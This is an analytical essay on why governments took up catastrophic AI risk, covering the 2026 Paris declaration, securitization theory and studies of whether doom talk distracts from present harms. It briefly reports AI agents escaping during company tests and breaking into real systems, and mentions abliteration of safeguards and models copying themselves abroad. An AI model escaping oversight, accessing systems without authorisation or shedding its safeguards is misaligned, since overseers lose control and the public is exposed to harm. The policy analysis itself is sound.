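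The promise about shutdowns is the most concrete. It covers training and internal use as well as products on sale, which matters because the agents that escaped in July did so during a company's own tests. But a developer promises only to be able to stop models that it still controls, so the promise would not help if a model had copied itself to servers abroad or the company had published its weights. The signatories acknowledge the problem of "abliteration", in which someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. They agreed on "the importance of addressing that risk" but did not say how they would address it.

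Other parts of the declaration would be useful even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system. The signatories agreed to publish the results of model tests in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who want to report a danger. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

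By the next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. The Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list, which left nine companies, and no explanation accompanied the change. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. The omission is not trivial, because verification means checking what companies and governments say, though a late edit could explain it.

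All of the first six governments on the Paris list except France had signed the September call. The other 15 of September's 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, were not on the Paris list on 10 November, and neither were China, Google and Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, but his government did not sign.

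By early December, no government had announced a law or an institution as a result of either text. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Security Council took up AI again on 24 November, but the subject was drones and the conduct of war. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes Guterres telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future". He had asked in 2023 for a treaty on such weapons by 2026.

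### Too weak, or unwelcome at any strength

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' speeches in September but thought they had missed the point. He wanted every country to license advanced AI, requiring companies to guarantee that a system was safe before building it and again before releasing it. Executives would face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm, and governments would halt work on AI that improves itself. Any company that could not meet basic requirements would lose access to the market.

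The last of these, making market access conditional, is the most awkward for the signatories because they could do it without American consent. The European Commission and the German chancellor speak for customers that no large AI company would want to lose, and the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had also suggested the measure. Neither declaration mentions it. A government that shut out a leading American model would deprive its own businesses of it and might provoke retaliation from Trump, which is a good practical reason for caution. The omission is also a sign of how much risk the leaders were ready to accept for the sake of control.

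Like Miotti's 2023 rule, the guarantee would in effect ban very capable models until someone can prove that they are safe. Aguirre may well see that as an advantage, but 20 governments had just signed a text in which they praised AI's potential to strengthen their economies.

The French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the red lines call, said in November that the Paris declaration was weak because it set no shared limits on risk. This criticism is correct, and the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul were by then almost two years overdue.

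The American government opposed the enterprise from the other side. Its strongest argument is that a UN institution would give China, Russia and many countries without an AI industry a say over the leading companies, most of which are American. Such a body might also take years to agree on a standard that a new model would make obsolete in months. These are fair objections to a regulator with authority over companies, but they are weaker against common tests and shared incident reports, which Washington was itself discussing with Beijing.

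The administration was also at odds with its own industry. Altman and Amodei had asked for global standards despite Trump's opposition to regulation (Swartz 2026, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*).

### Why the subject came back

The incidents with AI agents are the best-documented cause. The September call refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and the scientific panel issued its warning in response to the incidents. The timing also fits, since governments left the subject out in New Delhi in February, before the agents had escaped. After the incidents, leaders could cite events that had already happened rather than rely on a forecast about superintelligence.

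The second push came from the heads of AI companies. By late September, Amodei and Altman had "both called to slow the pace of AI development", according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The leaders' call mentions the warnings of "leading scientists and executives", and the Finnish announcement says that the heads of the largest American AI companies had been warning about the direction of their own firms. These accounts come from the participants themselves, which makes them better evidence than timing. Both executives had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, but now they were publicly asking to go slower, which made it harder for a prime minister to dismiss the concern as hostile to business.

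Earlier diplomacy explains the content of the leaders' requests better than their timing. The capability thresholds came from the Seoul summit. The proposed institution to set standards and enable verification closely resembles what Guterres's advisory body had said states might one day need. The Paris signatories listed what they had drawn on, including the companies' promises in Seoul, the Security Council session and the September call.

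Bengio was involved in most of these stages, from the 2023 statement on extinction to the Paris declaration. In 2025 he described loss of control to the Council, and nothing followed. A year later he described it again, this time citing break-ins that his listeners had read about in the news.

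## Competing explanations of the shift

The AI agents that broke into real computer systems in 2026 help explain why heads of government took up catastrophic risk again that September, but not why Sunak, von der Leyen and Guterres had repeated scientists' warnings three years earlier, when the best-known AI system was a chatbot that made up references. Five explanations cover most of what scholars, journalists and critics have suggested. More than one can be right, but they lead to different expectations about who would speak, when, and in what words.

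| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scientists persuaded politicians | Politicians repeat scientists' distinctive phrases and name the people who convinced them |
| Funded groups campaigned for the idea | It spreads first where those groups have staff, money and contacts |
| AI companies promoted it for their own benefit | Companies endorse the warning but resist binding duties |
| Diplomats applied ideas from the nuclear age | The speakers come from arms control, and some speak up before ChatGPT |
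| Events and new capabilities alarmed people | Concern rises after product releases and incidents, and grows as AI improves |

### What politicians took from scientists

Persuasion by scientists is the explanation with the best direct evidence. Von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk, ministers in Seoul borrowed a technical phrase from researchers who tested models, and Kissinger said he relied on "genius scientists". But persuasion explains where politicians got their words much better than when they chose to use them, because the same scientists were still giving the warning, with more evidence, when governments left it out of the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

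Politicians also repeated the extinction warning without adopting the policies proposed to prevent it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos: one from an institute that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity, one from an investor who wants AI unleashed, and one from researchers concerned with present injustice. They argue that each story makes some policies look like the only reasonable ones. The first, for example, makes a worldwide halt or strict central control seem necessary. Yet von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning and then offered start-ups access to supercomputers. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp and did not study what governments did with them.

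### Money and policy fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI policy fellows in Washington through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that they would draw officials' attention to distant catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading companies, including OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the programme brought technical expertise to a government that lacked it, and did not exist to promote a policy agenda.

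Scientific societies have sponsored fellows in Congress since the 1970s, so outside money for such posts is not unusual in Washington. But here a single donor with a known view about AI paid for many of the people advising on it. A fellow who drafts a senator's briefing may have more influence than a former president who signs an open letter, and the public can't easily see the fellow's influence.

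Money doesn't seem to have been enough. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In Washington, the Trump administration set out to win the AI race despite the network of fellows. Advocates did better in Britain, where people with similar concerns advised the government's taskforce, but they also had a prime minister who wanted a summit. Funded advocacy also doesn't explain Kissinger's 2018 essay or Fischer's column, since no known campaign reached either man.

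### Whether the companies wanted the warning

A commentator in the science magazine Undark asked why the people building AI are themselves raising the alarm about it. One suggested answer is that AI companies give up much less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms and costs of products they already sell. Bareis and colleagues add that talk of uncontrollable AI raises a company's value and guarantees it attention from politicians and journalists.

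Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt this explanation in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral, but its main points are easy to check. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also cite former OpenAI staff who alleged in 2024 that the company's agreements kept them from reporting safety risks to regulators. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a company might warn the public about future systems and still silence employees who complain about current ones.

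The companies also disagreed with each other. Meta sent two sceptics to Bletchley Park, and the head of Hugging Face told the Security Council that describing machines as if they were people could frighten the public. If commercial interest can lead some companies to warn of catastrophe and others to deny the risk, it does not explain much about either position.

Eric Schmidt, who introduced Kissinger to the subject, changed his view of existential risk from AI. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2016 he answered a question about extinction by suggesting that people would notice and start "turning these computers off". By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. He had a financial interest in the industry both times, so that interest alone cannot account for the change.

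Company interests better explain why the official texts demand so little. Companies set their own thresholds in Seoul. The Paris declaration of November 2026, which companies signed, was weaker on testing than the September call, which only leaders signed.

### The bomb as a template

James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks the fear of AI has causes unrelated to AI. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and asks why intelligent people believe in it. He mainly credits nuclear war, in his view the only real existential danger that technology has produced, with becoming the "template" for imagining others. Films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* taught audiences to expect uncontrolled science to destroy them. He also blames a loss of faith in democratic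 governments, which had failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008.

Lewis supports his dismissal with a list of disasters that never came, including mass famine and the exhaustion of oil. He also mentions a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, whereas Covid-19 killed seven million. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization put the true toll for 2020 and 2021 alone at about twice that, so the pundit was not far wrong. People prevented some other predicted disasters by acting on the predictions, as they did with the ozone layer.

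His explanation fits several of the cases better than his dismissal does. Kissinger warned of catastrophe from AI two weeks before ChatGPT's release, and disarmament campaigners turned a declaration on nuclear war into one on nuclear war and AI. But the CNAS researchers, who knew the nuclear treaties well, did not discuss extinction in their October 2022 report. Thinking about nuclear weapons did not lead people to fear superintelligence until somebody made the connection. The nuclear past had more effect on the proposed remedies. Almost every proposal for an inspectorate or a hotline comes from it, including some by people who never worked in arms control.

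### Events, and the gap in 2025

ChatGPT's release preceded nearly all the official statements, and the leaders' 2026 declarations came after the incidents with AI agents. Ian Bremmer's account of his meetings with heads of state also supports this explanation.

AI improved enormously from 2023 to early 2026, while the summit declarations contained less and less about severe risk. If capability alone drove concern, the New Delhi declaration should have contained the strongest warnings of the series. Politicians seem to have responded to things they could see, such as ChatGPT or a break-in, and much less to steady progress that only specialists were measuring. But even visible events did not determine their positions. After the incidents of 2026, Støre and Stubb called for compulsory testing, while Trump rejected international control.

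### Securitization and exceptional measures

Securitization theory helps separate the spread of a warning from its effects. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. In their account, a speaker with some authority declares that something people value, usually a state, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for exceptional measures. If the relevant audience agrees, the issue moves "beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, many Americans accepted detention without trial, which they would have rejected in ordinary times.

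Securitization theory does not address whether a threat is real. An audience can accept an imaginary danger or ignore a real one, so the success or failure of efforts to securitize AI does not show whether it is dangerous.

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver described macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state and may be all of humanity. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is a good example. Its signatories include scientists and company heads, the threat is extinction, and the audience includes every government. The only missing element is a call for exceptional measures.

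Many leaders accepted the description of AI as a catastrophic risk, but governments have not adopted exceptional measures in response. None of the summit texts or declarations stopped a company from training a model. The closest to an exceptional measure in the eight cases is the American control of chip exports, which protected one nation against another. Catastrophic AI risk is therefore a case of macrosecuritization that stalled after only part of its audience had accepted it.

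### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears spent his short career studying why this happens. His University of Toronto doctoral thesis examined ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each case, someone had called for extraordinary action on humanity's behalf. Sears found that these appeals failed when the great powers could not agree to put humanity's survival first and instead treated the danger as a national security issue. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this pattern.

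Sears presented this argument at an international relations conference in Montreal on 15 March 2023 and died in a fire there the next day, aged 35, according to the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which appealed to governments on humanity's behalf, is dated six days after his death.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, link Sears's finding to Buzan and Wæver's idea that people identify more strongly with a nation than with humanity because a nation has rivals to define itself against. Other scholars stress different obstacles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and concluded that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats. The author's summary of *Macrosecuritisation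 failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a paper on the history of the bomb, points out that people disagreed at the time about whether the weapon endangered humanity or required extraordinary measures, and suggests that the same may be true of AI. The argument fits Bletchley Park, where delegates disagreed about what the problem was.

Sears's account fits American policy after January 2025 very well. It fits the agreement between Trump and Xi less well, since two governments competing hard still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer a reason, arguing that a state trying to protect only itself can end up protecting others. A government that protects its own citizens by making companies block help with biological weapons makes everyone safer, and one that guards its models against Chinese spies also keeps them from terrorists. The two writers cite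 states that closed their biological weapons programmes for national reasons before negotiating a treaty.

This works only when a government sees AI itself as the danger to the nation. If it fears losing to a rival, protecting the nation means building AI faster.

### Two official ways of speaking

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how Americans had securitized AI in 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN, and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "control" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

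"Catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times, "security" 29 times and "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization", which occurred with "adversary" 18 times. People who wrote about catastrophe and people who wrote about AI in war were evidently having separate conversations, which is further evidence that the new framing did not simply grow out of the older military agenda. But "control" is a broad code that can refer to export controls as well as to control over AI systems, so the 41 pairings cannot all be counted as warnings about loss of control.

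Some government bodies described threats, naming an enemy, stressing urgency and justifying exceptional action. Others described risks, meaning conditions that might lead to harm later, and proposed precautions and rules. The table compares two documents by the share of all coded passages that fell into each category.

| Code | Biden's executive order on AI | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
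| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also mentions China 696 times. Schmidt, who did most to interest Kissinger in AI's dangers to humanity, chaired the commission and so also oversaw one of the main texts on the danger China poses through AI.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each body's purpose. They also noticed more language about threats under Trump's first administration and more about risks under Biden's, but had too few texts to be sure of the pattern.

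Most scientific bodies described AI as a risk to humanity, while government bodies described it as a risk to the nation. Statements from the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists combined the language of risk with concern for all of humanity. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement treats AI as a threat to humanity and goes beyond ordinary risk management. Leopold Aschenbrenner was an exception among the technical writers because he described the United States and the "free world" as the ones in danger.

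Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells study one country and a few texts, and hardly any of the speakers are diplomats. The State Department text they discuss, a September 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, mentions neither threats nor risks. They also count the scientists' dialogues as American, although two of the four founders are Chinese. They submitted the article in November 2024, before Trump's return to office and the 2026 incidents. Their employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, funded the work.

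They recommend that governments describe AI in terms of risk and eventually govern it through ordinary regulation. Drug and aircraft makers already report test results without a declared emergency. The September 2026 call takes much the same approach, since its signatories asked for mandatory testing without mentioning extinction.

The European Union was framing AI in terms of risk well before ChatGPT. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius 2025), a dissertation based on EU documents and interviews, describes how officials sorted uses of AI by level of risk and left out military uses. They wanted to protect fundamental rights, democracy and safety. The extinction warning that von der Leyen quoted therefore differed from the concerns behind the policy she was presenting, which helps to explain why it had so little effect on that policy.

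### Was the framing mistaken?

Politicians might have adopted the framing for all the reasons above and still been wrong. Bareis and colleagues try to show that the academic case for the framing rests on rarely stated assumptions. They found 233 entries in two scholarly journal databases, removed duplicates and papers that hardly discussed the subject, and read the remaining 81 closely.

Bareis and colleagues object to three habits in writing about AI risk. Many authors move from today's AI to a future system with consciousness or a will of its own, without explaining how one would become the other. Many put numbers on events that nobody has observed. One pair of philosophers, for example, speculated that AI systems built on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. And almost none discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that any powerful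 AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues think that the numbers make guesses look precise, and that warnings of a sudden takeover make readers feel they must act at once.

The complaint about missing conditions is the strongest, because a forecast about superintelligence that omits who owns the data centres also leaves out the easiest place to stop it. The complaint about consciousness matters less, since a machine could escape control without being conscious.

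The review is less informative about politicians. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases leave out part of the literature, and much AI safety research appears outside journals. No leader in the eight cases cited any of the 81 papers. Sunak had a government paper that a prominent sceptic had helped to review, and the leaders of September 2026 had reports of actual break-ins, two years after Bareis and colleagues ran their search. Bareis and colleagues also suggest that Elon Musk's alliance with Trump and J. D. Vance's ties to investors moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Vance's speech in Paris is evidence against this.

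Hobson and Corry are worried about power more than evidence. They ask who decides what "humanity" needs when somebody speaks for it. They point out that empires used violence in the name of civilisation and often excluded the people they ruled from the humanity they claimed to protect. They warn that existential security could likewise become the work of a "global security elite" that extends existing hierarchies. They think framing a danger as a risk rather than a threat makes this worse, because a threat can pass but a risk never quite ends, so exceptional powers may become permanent. Their example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions.

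The warning applies well to some of the proposals. A nuclear-style inspectorate might exempt the leading powers and police everyone else, and a pact between Washington and Beijing would leave other countries to accept whatever they decided. It applies less well to the 2026 declarations, whose signatories were mostly smaller states asking for some say over technology that others control. For these states, leaving AI to ordinary politics would also preserve a hierarchy, with American companies at the top.

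### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature* published an editorial in June 2023 telling readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, made a similar criticism and pointed out that some of the people issuing warnings were investing heavily in AI. Governments have limited time and money, and whatever they spend on superintelligence can't also be spent on addressing biased hiring software or faked images.

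Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument as a series of premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

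They found little support for the argument. California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several against deepfakes, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. They concede some trade-offs, because removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a machine from escaping control. Much of their evidence comes from American politics in 2023 and 2024, and part of it from one earlier essay. The evidence also doesn't remove the doubt about Bletchley Park's narrow programme.

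Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic danger, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the possible effects of AI.

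The alarming items made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first experiment, the rating rose by about 0.28 on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe may have expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

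The experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms inside governments, because a ministry has limited staff and cannot take on a second problem as easily as a newspaper reader can worry about one. The Paris summit is a better test. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, the organisers should have had more room for them after dropping it, but by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's account they neglected both.
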